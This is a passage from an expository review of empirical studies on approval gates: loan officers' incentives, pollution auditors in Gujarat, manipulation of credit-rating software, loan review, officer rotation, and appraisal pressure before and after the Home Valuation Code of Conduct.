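An employer would need to respond differently to lying and to self-deception. A threat to punish false ratings may stop an officer who knows that a loan is bad, but it won't stop one who has convinced herself that the loan is good, because she doesn't think she is lying. The bank would have to remove her bonus before she opened the file, or get the rating from somebody who has no bonus. Researchers could look for self-deception by making every officer read the whole file and then paying for accurate ratings. If officers on volume pay still rated the loans too highly, even though they lost money by doing so, they probably believed their ratings.

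### When an officer on volume pay needs a colleague's consent

The Indian officers decided alone, but *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a US bank where loan officers needed a committee at their branch to approve each loan.

In 2005, the bank moved about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80 percent of that salary plus a bonus. Managers wanted the officers to find new customers. Half of an officer's bonus score depended on the dollar amount he lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on the speed of decisions. As a safeguard, an officer could not take part in the bonus plan if reviewers later judged more than 5 percent of his approvals unsatisfactory.

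The bank assigned the new pay by personnel system rather than at random. It still ran two systems because it had grown through mergers, and the new pay applied to everyone in one of them. Officers could not switch systems. Agarwal and Ben-David compared the two groups in 2004, before the change, and found no significant differences in the applications they received or the loans they made. They then measured how much more the group with the new pay changed between 2004 and 2005 than the other group did. This method is sound if nothing else happened to only one of the groups in 2005. The managers told them that nothing had, but random assignment would have been a better safeguard against other differences between the groups.

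The officers on the new scheme made 31 percent more loans, and their average loan was 15 percent larger. They got a larger share of applications approved, without bringing in more applications or better ones. In 17 percent of their loans, they lent more than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5 percent among the other officers.

These loans also defaulted more often. Within a year, 5.2 percent were at least 90 days overdue, against 4.2 percent in the comparison group, an increase of 24 percent (28 percent after adjusting for officer, industry and month). Most of these loans would have been made under the old scheme as well, so the extra loans may have been much riskier than the average. If 100 loans used to produce 4.2 defaults and 131 now produce 6.8, the extra 31 had a default rate of more than 8 percent, about twice the usual rate, assuming the original 100 performed as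 before. In reality, some of the original borrowers probably defaulted because the bank had lent them more.

A committee had approved all of these loans. It consisted of the branch manager and the branch's loan officers, though most branches had only one officer. The manager's pay and career depended on how her credit decisions turned out, not on the officers' bonuses, so she had a good reason to refuse a doubtful loan.

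But nearly everything she knew about the applicant came from the officer. He checked the documents, ordered the credit reports, interviewed the business owner and summed up his opinion in a risk rating. If the owner gave a vague answer about why his biggest customer had left, the officer could leave it out. The manager would then see a file with a good credit score and no obvious problem. That put her in the position of the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. The officer also had a seat on the committee, and he now earned more if it decided quickly. Decisions had taken roughly 40 days, and they now came about three days sooner.

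Agarwal and Ben-David found signs in the bank's records that soft information was missing. The approved loans looked as safe as before, with similar credit scores and interest rates, but more of them defaulted. External credit scores counted for almost twice as much in the new group's approval decisions. The officers' own risk ratings counted for about a third as much and no longer predicted which borrowers would default. The average rating did not change, so these officers don't seem to have inflated their ratings overall.

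This evidence is indirect, because soft information is by definition what the records leave out. Part of the rise in defaults also has a simpler explanation, since the new scheme produced many more loans that exceeded the customer's request, and such loans defaulted more often in both groups. Nor do the records show what anybody said in the committees. The managers may have been misled, outargued or rushed, or may have gone along with a colleague whose bonus was at stake. Any of these would fit the figures, and all of them suggest that paying approvers for good decisions isn't enough if the proposer controls what the approver knows and votes alongside her.

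The bank's risk management division, which was further from the deals, monitored the pilot every month. At the beginning of 2006, it told senior management that defaults were higher than expected and recommended ending the scheme. The bank put everybody back on a fixed salary, but by then it had a year's worth of loans that it couldn't take back.

### Taking auditors out of the client's hands

Both banking experiments raised the reward for approval. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead removed an existing reward for approval.

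Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and writes a report. The regulator, not the auditor, decides whether the factory may operate, and it can fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity. But a clean report helps a factory avoid these penalties, and the factory chose and paid the auditor.

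Hardly anyone trusted the audit results, even though the formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories reported paying about Rs 24,000 on average for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around Rs 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all of their readings.

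The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group continued to hire its own auditors. For the other, they made these changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory got.
- The auditor received a flat Rs 45,000 from a central fund, and nothing from the factory.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
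- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely his readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got Rs 52,500, the next quarter Rs 40,000 and the least accurate quarter Rs 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories that still hired their own auditors, without telling those auditors in advance. The auditors had reported 73 percent of particulate (soot and dust) readings as just below the legal limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. The colleges found 59 percent of readings over the limit, compared with the 7 percent the auditors had reported.

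Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules, the figure was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80 percent. An unusually large number of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit.

Several firms audited factories in both groups at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit where the new rules applied. The reform therefore worked by changing how auditors behaved, not by selecting more honest ones. Self-deception is also an unlikely explanation for most of the false reports, because a firm that sincerely misread its instruments would have done so in both groups. Nor can misreading explain a false report when the firm never took the reading.

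Duflo and colleagues contrast their results with an argument by Bazerman and others that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But assigning auditors at random also broke up their relationships with clients, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an auditor who has worked for the same client for years would respond similarly to back-checks.

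Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This makes sense because a factory slightly over the limit was unlikely to be punished harshly, even if its auditor reported honestly. The regulator took its harshest measures in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

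The size of the drop depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue against capping because these factories had long records of violations and the readings were probably real.

In any given year, around three in ten factories filed no audit report, a problem that better auditors can do little to fix. The dirtiest of the factories that could still choose their auditors seem to have been especially likely to skip the audit.

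### Which parts of the Gujarat reform mattered

Every factory in the new group got the whole package of reforms, because there were too few factories to test the parts separately. The results therefore don't show whether an organisation could copy only the cheapest part and get the same effect. There is some weaker evidence on individual parts.

The best evidence concerns the accuracy bonus, which began only in the second year. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules had been falling during the first year, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When the bonus started, the reported figures jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. This is consistent with auditors reporting more truthfully once they were paid for accuracy. But there was also a new draw of auditors at the start of the second year, and the researchers had shown the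 auditors how their first-year readings scored. Either might have contributed to the jump.

Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. When the colleges began checking factories that hired their own auditors, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at those factories, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

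Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have helped. Audit firms that worked in both groups received the higher fees and still made false reports for the clients who hired them. A higher fee may still strengthen a back-check, since a well-paid auditor has more to lose if caught. There is no separate evidence on the effect of the random draw.

Each part seems to need the others. If a central fund pays the auditor but the factory still picks him, he gets more work by being lenient. If a random draw picks him but nobody checks his readings, the factory can bribe him. If someone checks his readings but he depends on the factory for next year's contract, he may still risk getting caught to build a reputation for leniency. And a fee that doesn't cover the cost of the measurements encourages him to invent them.

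The accuracy bonus also avoided the problem with paying approvers for each refusal. It rewarded agreement with a second measurement, so an auditor had no reason to exaggerate a factory's pollution. This works well for emissions, which another person can measure again ten days later, but a loan officer's opinion of a borrower's character would be much harder to check this way.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300, mostly from reduced pollution harm. They describe these numbers as far from definitive. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers promoted the findings within Indian government agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

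### Careers, long relationships and threats

Experiments are good at showing the effects of changing a bonus or a fee. But many of the pressures on approvers take years to build up, and researchers can't easily assign those at random.

The Indian loan officers worked in sessions of about an hour, and their bonuses came to about one and a half times their normal hourly wage. No sales agent called to hurry them, and no superior was waiting for quarterly figures. Cole and colleagues warn that a laboratory experiment probably understates the effect of career worries. In a real bank, such worries could make an approver more careful, because a bad loan may hurt her chances of promotion, or less careful, if the person who decides on promotions wants the loan made.

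At the US bank, the branch managers and loan officers already knew one another, but the experiment changed only the officers' pay, so it can't show whether a manager who had worked with an officer for ten years was easier to persuade than one who had just arrived. Under the new scheme, however, the approval rate rose by 2.5 percentage points more for applications from long-serving officers. Agarwal and Ben-David think these officers worried less about their careers. The officers may also have been better at getting a loan past a manager who trusted them.

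The Gujarat experiment lasted two years and the auditors knew it would end, so the promise of future work was probably less valuable to them than it would be under a permanent reform. But a permanent reform would give factories time to befriend the people who do the back-checks, and Duflo and colleagues mention that the results might fade for this reason. They also point out that assigning a new auditor every year would be expensive in financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes time. Longer assignments would save money but give the auditor and client time to grow close.

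Threats are the hardest kind of pressure to study by experiment. No ethics board would let researchers tell randomly chosen auditors that they will be sacked or blackmailed if they object to the accounts. The rules that protect participants even prevented Cole and colleagues from running sessions in which loan officers might lose their own money, so to test the fear of losing money, they first gave each officer Rs 200 ($4.50) to lose. The risk of losing it made little difference to the officers' decisions. But the risk of losing a $4.50 gift is a poor proxy for the risk of losing a job, and an auditor whose largest client is about to leave might behave quite differently.

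## Bank records of loans that needed approval

Banks keep records of what a loan officer entered, who approved the loan and whether the borrower paid it back. These records cover years of ordinary work by people with sales targets and careers at stake. At two large European banks, loan officers earned more if they lent more. One bank let a formula decide on its consumer loans, while the other sent its riskier mortgages to a risk manager.

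### When a formula decides

Berg and colleagues studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at more than 1,000 branches between May 2008 and June 2010. The loan officer entered the customer's details, and the software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). Part of the rating came from facts the officer could hardly change, such as the customer's age, record with an outside credit agency and history with the bank. The rest came from the customer's income, living costs, assets and debts, which the officer typed in. If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the software rejected the application. The officer could not overrule it or argue for the customer, but he could change the figures he had entered and ask for a new rating as often as he liked.

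He had good reason to try, because he earned a fee for each loan and a bonus of up to 25 percent of his salary, and neither depended on whether the customer repaid. The fee for an approved loan was about 20 times what he gained from improving an acceptable rating by one notch, so his main incentive was to get loans approved. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week. Its risk managers later compared a random sample of loans with the paperwork, but nobody checked each loan before the bank paid it out.

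Officers averaged 1.83 attempts per application. Most applications needed only one, but one went through 69. On 4 May 2009, when the cut-off stood at 11, an officer made these five attempts at a loan of EUR 4,000:

| Time | Monthly income (EUR) | Existing debts (EUR) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:14:28 pm | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Software rejects it |
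| 4:15:00 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Passes, but the officer withdraws it |
| 4:15:31 pm | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:16:23 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Bank makes the loan |

The whole process took 13 minutes. The extra EUR 50 of income may have been an honest correction, but the changes to the debts are much harder to explain. The officer seems to have reconsidered the debt figure of 10,000 and replaced it with 19,000, but when that failed he went back to 10,000 within a minute.

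The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, so anyone who opened the file later would have seen a customer with EUR 10,000 of debts and an acceptable rating. Berg and colleagues found the other four attempts in a separate risk-management system that the bank had rarely used, and loan officers generally didn't know it stored them.

Until the end of 2008, the cut-off was 14, and officers made an average of 2.1 attempts for applications first rated 14 and 3.2 for those first rated 15. In January 2009 the bank grew worried about the economy and tightened the cut-off to 11, but left officers' sales targets unchanged. The jump in attempts moved with the cut-off. Officers now made an average of 1.9 attempts for applications first rated 11 and 2.8 for those first rated 12. Before the change, they had made only 1.9 for those rated 12. They also put less effort into applications rated 15,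 which were now far from passing. Officers probably made more attempts for applications rated 12 because these now failed the cut-off, not because they suddenly needed more corrections.

Even so, the formula stopped most of the applications it was supposed to stop. About 16 percent of those that failed on the first attempt had passed by the last.

### Corrections and manipulation

The extra attempts could have been honest corrections, made because someone mistyped or a customer remembered a savings account halfway through the interview. If so, loans with many attempts should have defaulted about as often as other loans with the same final rating.

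Loans that took more attempts defaulted more often, but only at the cut-off. After January 2009, 7.8 percent of loans with a final rating of exactly 11 defaulted within a year if the officer had made one or two attempts, and 10.1 percent did if he had made more. Under the old cut-off, the figures for loans rated 14 were 7.1 and 12.1 percent. At better ratings, where officers had no cut-off to get past, default rates did not vary consistently with the number of attempts. Across all the loans, about 1.6 more attempts (one standard deviation) went with 10 to 15 percent more defaults.

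Loans defaulted more often when the officer's rating attempts followed each other quickly, which suggests that the officer was trying out numbers rather than checking them. Lowering the customer's recorded debts or living costs also went with more defaults, but raising recorded income or assets did not. Officers need a document to add income but not to leave out a debt. The first rating predicted which customers would default, but the improvement from the first rating to the last did not.

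This evidence relies on the first attempt being roughly honest, which is plausible because officers thought it would not be kept. If the bank began to punish repeated attempts, some officers would probably work out an acceptable figure before typing anything. Experienced officers may have done this already. Their loans defaulted more often than those of other officers who had made the same number of attempts, and Berg and colleagues suspect that the experienced officers had learned which changes would work.

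*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the journal version of the study, found manipulation across the workforce rather than among a few rogue officers. Officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. This fits the simple model of pressure, since these officers probably had the most to gain from another loan. The study estimates that the officers' incentives cost the bank 1.5 percentage points of its return on equity. Berg and colleagues conclude that a bank that relies on hard information must either stop skewing its officers' incentives or have a robust way to catch false entries.

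### When a person decides

The mortgage bank that Berg studied on his own also had a formula, but used it mainly to decide which applications went to a risk manager. The formula used the borrower's rating, from 1 (best) to 12, and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Until April 2009, an application went to a risk manager only if the loan was larger than the value of the house, since some borrowers also wanted to cover taxes and broker's fees. From May 2009, the bank also sent risk managers applications from borrowers with worse ratings and small deposits.

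Loans that a risk manager had approved defaulted more often within two years than loans that loan officers approved alone (3.18 percent compared with 2.81 percent), but the risk managers got harder cases. The average application they received was for 102 percent of the value of the house, compared with 71 percent for the rest, and their borrowers had worse ratings. Within each rating grade, the reviewed loans defaulted less often than the others.

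A fairer comparison takes borrowers just on either side of the line. These are the default rates for loans of 90 to 100 percent of the value of the house:

| Borrower's rating | February 2008 to April 2009 | May 2009 to September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4% (no review) | 4.4% (no review) |
| 6 | 14.2% (no review) | 2.5% (review) |

When loan officers decided on both groups, borrowers rated 6 defaulted more often than those with the better rating of 5. Once risk managers reviewed the applications rated 6, those loans defaulted less often than loans to borrowers rated 5. Defaults also fell among borrowers rated 5, probably in large part because the economy was improving. If defaults among borrowers rated 6 had fallen in the same proportion, their default rate would have been about 6.6 percent. It was 2.5 percent, some 60 percent lower.

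Berg's full estimates, which adjust for other differences between borrowers and loans, are close to this. Review cut the odds of default by about 59 percent when he compared the groups before and after May 2009, and by 66 percent when he compared loans on either side of the line after that date. The bank's staff told him that the line did not affect pricing or anything else besides review.

The figures could also mislead if loan officers altered the details of their worst applications to turn a 6 into a 5 and so avoid review. Defaults would then rise among loans rated 5 and fall among loans rated 6, and review would appear to work even if the risk managers did nothing useful. To correct for this, Berg classified each application by the details the officer first entered instead of the final ones. The estimated effect of review shrank from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9, so some officers did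 avoid review this way, but this accounts for only a small part of the difference in defaults.

Several of the risk managers' decisions would have been difficult for a formula. One applicant's file included the rental income from a flat twice, both times without deducting utilities and heating. The risk manager corrected the income and refused the loan. A couple on temporary contracts wanted to borrow EUR 500,000 with no down payment. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw that both had excellent grades from top universities, and approved the loan. A risk manager also approved a loan for an IT specialist whose repayments would take 60 percent of her income, because she had substantial savings, could easily find another job and could spread the loan over more years if she needed to.

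An approver can always cut defaults by refusing more loans, so it matters which loans the risk managers refused. Berg makes a rough estimate. Suppose that 5 percent of the reviewed loans would have defaulted without review, and that the risk managers brought this down to 2.5 percent by removing a third of them. The loans they removed must then have had a default rate of 10 percent. (Berg's text says 15 percent, which does not follow from his own formula. It is what the same sum gives if the risk managers removed a fifth of the loans, close to the share they refused.)

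A default rate of 10 percent over two years is about 5 percent a year. The bank expected to recover about 69 percent of such a loan after a default, so it would have lost roughly 1.5 percent of the money lent each year, more than its profit margin of about 1 percent. Refusing these loans therefore saved the bank money on average. But at least 85 percent of the people the risk managers turned down would have kept up their payments for those two years. The bank's understanding that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications protects these people only crudely.

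### How review changes what loan officers report

Lending to a small business depends more on opinions, such as whether the owner is a good manager, than mortgage lending does, where the applicant provides payslips and a valuation of the house. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studied 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks that used the same software. The loan officer answered seven questions about the firm's management and prospects, and the software combined his answers with the firm's accounts to produce a rating from 1 to 8 (best). He could then override the rating if he gave a reason.

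A credit officer had to approve about 78 percent of the ratings and could correct them. The loan officers' pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent. The credit officers had no such incentive, and their superiors judged them partly on the quality of the loans.

Loan officers proposed ratings about 0.2 notches higher when they knew that somebody would review them. This is equivalent to raising one client in five by one notch. The officers seem to have inflated their ratings because they expected the reviewer to lower them.

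The credit officers reversed only about one in eight of the notches that loan officers had added. They were more likely to reverse an override (about one in six) and hardly ever reversed a rating that the loan officer had raised through answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers relied more on those answers, while newer ones relied more on overrides. After a correction, loan officers inflated their next rating just as much as before.

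At the two banks that had records of defaults, the loan officers' opinions helped predict which clients would default. Among clients with weak accounts whose ratings needed no approval, 12.5 percent defaulted, and those whose rating the loan officer had raised by a notch were 4 percentage points less likely to do so. The loan officers' opinions were about as informative when a credit officer reviewed them, but the credit officers' corrections didn't help predict defaults.

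This is the best evidence against assuming that a second signature always improves a decision, but it has weaknesses. The records contain only 161 defaults, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Most of the comparison is between banks that always required approval and banks that hardly ever did, and those banks may have differed in other ways. Once Brown and colleagues allowed for the loan officers' experience, the inflation at the one bank with plenty of both kinds of rating was about half as large and could have been due to chance. They also tested whether review made the ratings more accurate, while Berg tested whether it stopped bad loans, and a credit officer might stop some bad loans without improving the ratings much.

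Brown and colleagues mention a study by Thomas Mosk with a different result, in which loan officers manipulated information less after they lost the power to decide on loans themselves. The managers who took over the decisions wanted much the same things as the officers, so the officers had little reason to exaggerate. But those managers may also have done little to stop bad loans. An organisation that sees no exaggeration in its proposals should therefore check whether its approvers ever disagree with the proposers.

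Responsibility can also make a loan officer's reports more accurate. Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority in 2002 and 2003. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found that a bank's internal ratings predicted loan outcomes better after this reform. They were also more predictive when the loan officer and the branch president who approved the loan had worked together for longer. A long relationship can help an approver understand what a proposer tells her, although it can also lead to capture.

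### Rotating loan officers

A bank that can't verify a loan officer's opinion of a firm can assign the firm to another officer and see whether she agrees. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a large multinational bank in Argentina that recommended changing a firm's loan officer after three years. Each officer advised the bank on how much to lend to a firm and also rated the firm's risk every month, so a bad rating could reflect badly on the officer's earlier advice.

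During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and less useful. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 defaulted no more often than firms rated 1 (the best rating), after allowing for how other banks rated the same firms. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. The officers had begun to report bad news they had previously withheld.

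Only 58 percent of the officers who reached this point handed over the firm within the next three months. Those who kept it had changed their ratings in the same way, so the prospect of a handover was enough to change them. The bank also had a computer rate the firms from their accounts and repayment records. Those ratings showed no such change, so the firms probably had not suddenly become easier to judge.

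The officers' careers suggest why they waited. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms. If he said nothing, the firm might recover and nobody would know. But if his successor found the problem, the damage to his career was two to four times as large. She had no reason to cover for him, because the earlier lending wasn't her responsibility. Officers in the oldest quarter, whose reputations were already established, didn't change their ratings as the handover approached.

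The study shows that people report more honestly when they expect an independent person to look at the same facts soon. Back-checks rely on the same effect. The bank rotated the people who proposed loans and reported on them, so the study does not show what would happen if a bank rotated its risk managers.

Rotation can make approvals worse if the next person has no facts to check. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied an Indian bank that lent to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes. The farmers repaid each loan in one sum after a year, and loan officers changed branches after about three years. An officer near the end of his term therefore knew his loans would fall due under his successor. Loans from the last six months of a term were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans from the final month were 22 percent more likely.

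When one of these loans went bad, the bank couldn't tell whether the old officer had chosen the farmer carelessly or the new one had done too little to collect the money, so neither had much to fear. But the bank did record which farmers had defaulted before. Officers were less likely to lend to those farmers towards the end of their own terms than at the beginning, apparently because a successor could look up the earlier defaults.

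### Pay, blame, information and human judgement

The results for the formula and the risk managers are not directly comparable, because the formula was used for consumer loans and the risk managers decided on mortgages. Nobody knows how many consumer loans would have defaulted without the formula. The mortgage bank also used a formula to determine what its risk managers saw, and loan officers there also tampered with the inputs. Still, the records help narrow down what makes a gate work.

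The approver's pay can't be the whole explanation. The formula was more independent than any human approver, in that no one could offer it a bonus or threaten its career, but loan officers got around it by typing in false figures. A fixed salary protected the risk managers from the temptation that volume pay had created in the Indian experiment, but it gave them no reason to study a file closely.

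Blame did give them a reason. Berg thinks the mortgage review worked because the loan officer and the risk manager wanted opposite things, as in the theory of advocates. He tested two other explanations. If risk managers simply had more experience, review should have made the most difference to the loans of inexperienced loan officers, but it made about as much difference to the loans of experienced ones. If loan officers were going easy on existing customers, review should have mattered more for those customers, and it didn't. The test of experience is rather indirect, though, because it compares loan officers with each other. A specialist who reads mortgage files all day may know things that even a veteran loan officer does not.

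The Swiss credit officers were also accountable for loan quality rather than volume, but their corrections did not improve the ratings. The branch managers in the US volume-pay study were accountable for their credit decisions too, and they still approved worse loans. Making approvers accountable may be necessary for sound decisions, but it does not seem to be enough.

The results fit better with differences in what these approvers could find out. The mortgage risk managers received the payslips and the house valuation, and could ask for more. The Swiss credit officers also saw the whole file, but the opinions in it were the loan officer's, and the US branch managers also relied on what the loan officer told them. The formula used only the figures the loan officer typed in. The approvers did best where they could compare the proposer's claims with evidence he hadn't written. No bank in these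 studies changed its approvers' information without also changing their pay or responsibilities, so this conclusion rests on comparing quite different banks.

In some cases it took human judgement to think of asking for a CV, or to notice that an old house needed work nobody had budgeted for. But software could have stopped the EUR 4,000 loan by keeping every attempt and requiring a document before EUR 13,000 of debt could be removed. A risk manager who saw only the fifth attempt would probably have approved the loan.

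## Property appraisers before and after lenders lost influence over them

A mortgage valuation helps a risk manager only if the person who wrote it felt free to give a low figure. In the United States that person is usually an appraiser, a licensed professional from outside the lender. Once a buyer and seller have agreed on a price and the buyer has applied for a mortgage, an appraiser visits the house and looks up recent sales of similar houses nearby. She adjusts those prices for differences such as size and condition, then combines them into an estimate of the house's value.

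### Why a low appraisal can stop a sale

Lenders measure a loan against the lower of the purchase price and the appraised value. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $400,000 for a house and wants to borrow 80 percent of it, or $320,000. If the appraiser values the house at $420,000, the loan doesn't change. If she values it at $380,000, an 80 percent loan comes to only $304,000. The buyer must then find another $16,000, pay for mortgage insurance or a higher interest rate, persuade the seller to lower the price, or give up the house. The appraiser has no formal power to refuse the loan, but a value below the contract price often works as a veto.

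The seller wants the agreed price, and the loan officer and estate agents usually earn a commission only if the sale goes through. The buyer's interests are mixed. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, points out that buyers can take a low appraisal as a warning that they are overpaying and use it to renegotiate. But a buyer who badly wants the house may not welcome that warning.

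Appraisers rarely value a home below its purchase price. Ding and Nakamura (2015), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct*, cite a study of loans that Fannie Mae bought in 1993, in which 65 percent of appraisals were above the purchase price, 30 percent matched it exactly and only 5 percent were below it. Some low appraisals were missing because they had caused the sales to fall through, but that can't explain why so many independent estimates matched the price exactly. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that both exact matches and defaults were more common where a slightly lower value would have pushed the borrower into a more expensive band of mortgage insurance.

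### Washington Mutual and eAppraiseIT

In the spring of 2006 Washington Mutual, then the country's largest savings and loan institution, hired eAppraiseIT, an appraisal management company. Such companies pass lenders' orders on to individual appraisers. According to the New York Attorney General's complaint, as summarised by the state's highest court in *People v First Am. Corp* (Ciparick, 2011), the bank wanted "a structural buffer" between its own staff and the appraisers. The bank soon became eAppraiseIT's largest client, providing close to 30 percent of the firm's New York business.

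Within weeks, Washington Mutual's loan staff were complaining that the values were too low for loans to close. Their contract let them ask for a "reconsideration of value", which is reasonable if the appraiser has missed something, such as a second bathroom. But an eAppraiseIT executive complained that loan officers named the exact figure they needed, or asked repeatedly about the same house, without offering new information, according to the trial judge in *People v First Am. Corp* (Ramos, 2009). In September 2006 a Washington Mutual executive told eAppraiseIT's parent company, First American, that he would welcome talks about more business if "the appraisal issues are resolved".

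eAppraiseIT resisted at first. Then, in February 2007, the bank told it to stop using its own panel and send the work to "proven appraisers" chosen by the bank's loan staff. Appraisers would keep their places on this list according to how often they came in "on value". The firm's president wrote to First American that "we have agreed to roll over and just do it". In April he described the arrangement as a violation of federal rules, but First American told the firm to continue.

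Attorney General Andrew Cuomo sued First American and eAppraiseIT that November. By then, eAppraiseIT had provided Washington Mutual with about 262,000 appraisals, according to the New York Attorney General's *NY Attorney General Sues First American and Its Subsidiary* (2007). Cuomo's office said federal law barred it from suing the bank itself, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Suit alleges appraisal firm hiked values*. The bank replied that inflated appraisals were against its interests. That may have been true of loans it kept, but it sold many of its mortgages, and a loan officer on commission gained from closing a loan even if the borrower later defaulted. First American told the property news service Inman (2007) that Cuomo had taken a handful of e-mails out of context.

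The case went to trial in 2012. Appraisers testified that they stopped getting work after years of satisfactory service, and later learned they had been taken off the list for refusing to supply the values the loan officers wanted. An expert witness said that the firm's valuations were generally higher than independent benchmarks. The companies settled for $7.8 million, according to the New York Attorney General's *A.G. Schneiderman Secures $7.8 Million Settlement With First American Corporation And Eappraiseit* (2012). The e-mails are strong evidence that the bank pressed the firm and the firm gave in, but much weaker evidence of how far the pressure raised the typical valuation.

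The firm was supposed to protect appraisers from the bank, but it depended on the bank for income. The bank could therefore influence thousands of appraisals by pressuring one company.

### The Home Valuation Code of Conduct

Within a week of suing, Cuomo sent subpoenas to Fannie Mae and its competitor Freddie Mac about the loans they had bought from Washington Mutual and other banks, according to Calculated Risk's *NY AG Subpoenas Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (2007). HousingWire's *Revised appraisal code generates conflict* reports that he also threatened to sue them. In March 2008 both companies agreed to buy mortgages only from lenders that followed a code for appraisals, and a revised version took effect on 1 May 2009. Since the two companies accounted for about 69 percent of new mortgages in 2009, few lenders could ignore the code.

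The text, the FHFA's *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (2008) (the FHFA is the federal agency that regulates the two companies), forbade lenders and firms acting for them to:

- withhold payment or future work from an appraiser, or promise more, in order to influence a value;
- make an order or a fee depend on the value;
- ask for a value before the appraiser had finished her report, or give her a target value or loan amount;
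- order a second appraisal without good reason to think the first was flawed, except as part of routine quality control;
- let loan production staff, or anyone paid commission on completed loans, choose appraisers or discuss values with them.

Mortgage brokers and estate agents could no longer choose or pay the appraiser either. A lender that dropped an appraiser from its list had to give her written reasons. Lenders also had to send borrowers a copy of the appraisal, test a random 10 percent of their appraisals, and report any bad results to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which could make the lender buy back the loan.

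The lender could still ask an appraiser to explain her reasoning or correct a factual error. It could also give her the sales contract, despite the ban on target values. The contract states the price, so the appraiser for a house purchase still knew what value would let the deal go through.

The code was weaker than the Gujarat reform, which assigned auditors at random and had outsiders recheck their work. Under the code, the lender or a company it hired still chose the appraiser, and the lender checked the appraisals itself.

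### What happened to valuations and loans

House prices were falling when the code took effect, so a simple comparison of appraisals before and after it would be misleading. Ding and Nakamura used the fact that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may not buy mortgages above a certain size, which was $417,000 in most of the country. The code did not apply to larger loans. They compared the six months before April 2009 with the six months from June, using records that included applications the lenders had turned down. These are the shares of appraisals below the contract price:

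| Price of the house | Before the code | After the code | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low enough for a loan under the code | 11.0% | 15.2% | +4.2 |
| Higher | 11.4% | 14.2% | +2.7 |

After adjusting for lender, city and neighbourhood, Ding and Nakamura estimate that the code raised the share of low appraisals by 2.1 percentage points. The true effect was probably larger, because most of their comparison group may also have been under the code. Their appraisal records gave the rounded price of each house but not the size of the loan, so they used houses above a certain price as the comparison group. Fewer than a quarter of the buyers in that group took out a loan too large for the code to cover. When Ding and Nakamura limited the group to more expensive houses, where such loans were more common, the estimate rose to 3.3 points.

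The effect was strongest in the first three months, at 3.0 points, and averaged 1.9 points over the first year. Valuations at least 5 percent above the contract price also became less common, though this estimate is less certain. About 85 percent of appraisals under the code still matched or exceeded the contract price. Ding and Nakamura conclude that values remained inflated on average.

The increase in low appraisals made mortgages harder to get. Before the code, lenders rejected 3.2 percent of applications for loans it would later cover because the house was not worth enough, and 5.6 percent in the comparison group of large loans. Both rates then fell, but the rate for covered loans fell by 1.2 percentage points less than it would have if it had followed the rate for large loans. Large loans are a somewhat weak comparison because the share of them that lenders rejected for any reason fell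 from 24 percent to 17 percent in the same months. If lending on expensive houses was recovering for reasons unrelated to the code, the comparison overstates the code's effect.

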